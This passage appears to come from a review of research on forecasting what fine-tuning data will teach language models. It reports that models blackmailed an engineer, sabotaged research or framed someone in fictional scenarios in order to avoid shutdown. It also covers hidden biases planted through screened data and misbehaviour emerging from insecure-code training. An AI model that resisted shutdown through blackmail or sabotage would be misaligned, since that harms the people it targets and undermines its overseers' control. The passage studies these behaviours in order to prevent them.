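If the data contain a faint signal about pandas, it should now affect the answers as training would have done. The researchers tested this on texts that people and language models had screened to remove any visible connection with the target. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the share of answers that named the target:

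| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are good. The Reagan forecast is in the right direction but far too low, and the New York forecast is in the wrong direction. The researchers also chose the best result from a range of values of α, and someone making a real forecast would not know which value was best. Still, a keyword search and a language model acting as judge detected nothing in any of the four datasets, so the activations contain some information that the text does not show.

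Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Alignment Forecasting*, with over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a misbehaviour such as flattery or deception. Their forecaster combines four numbers. The first two are how often that misbehaviour appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already shows it. The other two are ratings from an AI agent that reads the dataset and judges how coherently the data push towards that misbehaviour and how strongly they push towards misbehaviour of any kind.

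The forecaster was fitted only to weaker models, then tested on datasets it had not seen and on the five most capable models. Given two cases, it rated the one where the misbehaviour emerged as riskier than the one where it did not 80% of the time. Leading language models that were simply asked the question scored between 48% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour did slightly worse than guessing.

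These forecasts were made before training, but they are far from dependable. When half the cases were positive, the forecaster got about 30% wrong. Its average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always predicting the overall rate of 22%. The outcomes came from multiple-choice questions, and each fine-tuning dataset had only 1,000 examples. Using the forecasts to filter real training data usually produced models that did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

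The forecaster also relies almost entirely on the agent's rating of how broadly a dataset encourages misbehaviour. That works if a careful reader can see something wrong with the data. None of the 32 datasets consisted of number lists or old bird names, so the test doesn't show whether the forecaster could detect a problem that no reader would notice.

### Teaching reasons

Developers face the opposite problem when they want good behaviour to spread. In 2025 Anthropic found that its models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempt to train its models not to do this. The main test averaged results from three such scenarios, which gave the model a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

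They first trained it on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the test and in which the assistant resisted temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses to such scenarios, in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much data of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

A very different dataset did equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In it, a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which faces no temptation itself, gives thoughtful advice in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The model trained on this advice also did best in a separate, broader audit, whereas training on test-like scenarios had not reduced misbehaviour in such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it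 misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The advice format was not enough by itself. Before training, Claude had also rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers left out this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. They found this by removing one step at a time and retraining, and could not have learned it from the format of the data.

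Kutasov and colleagues made one successful prediction. They reasoned that if the advice worked because it taught principles, then documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well should work too. Together, these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers had predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. They acknowledge that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, which limits their ability to predict what will happen in new settings.

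In the December statement announcing a change of aims for Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is less encouraging than the results from May but consistent with them, since they include a clear case of training that failed to carry over. It suggests that seven months later the company still couldn't reliably predict which training would carry over.

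Training on 6,000 examples of bad code can corrupt a model's whole character, while training on 10,000 examples of good conduct barely improves it. This may be because a model generalises from the motive that its examples suggest. Insecure code written for no legitimate reason suggests malice, but the same kind of code in a lesson does not. An assistant that ignores a chance to blackmail someone reveals little about its motive unless it also states its reasons. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it was proposed after they were known. To test it, researchers would have to rate the apparent motives in new datasets before training on them.

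Forecasts made before training can do better than chance when the data look wrong to a reader, and activations sometimes reveal a hidden bias. Neither method can yet reliably estimate how large an effect will be. The other methods need a trained model, so developers who want to know what a dataset will teach still have to train on many versions of it and test the results, as Kutasov's team did.
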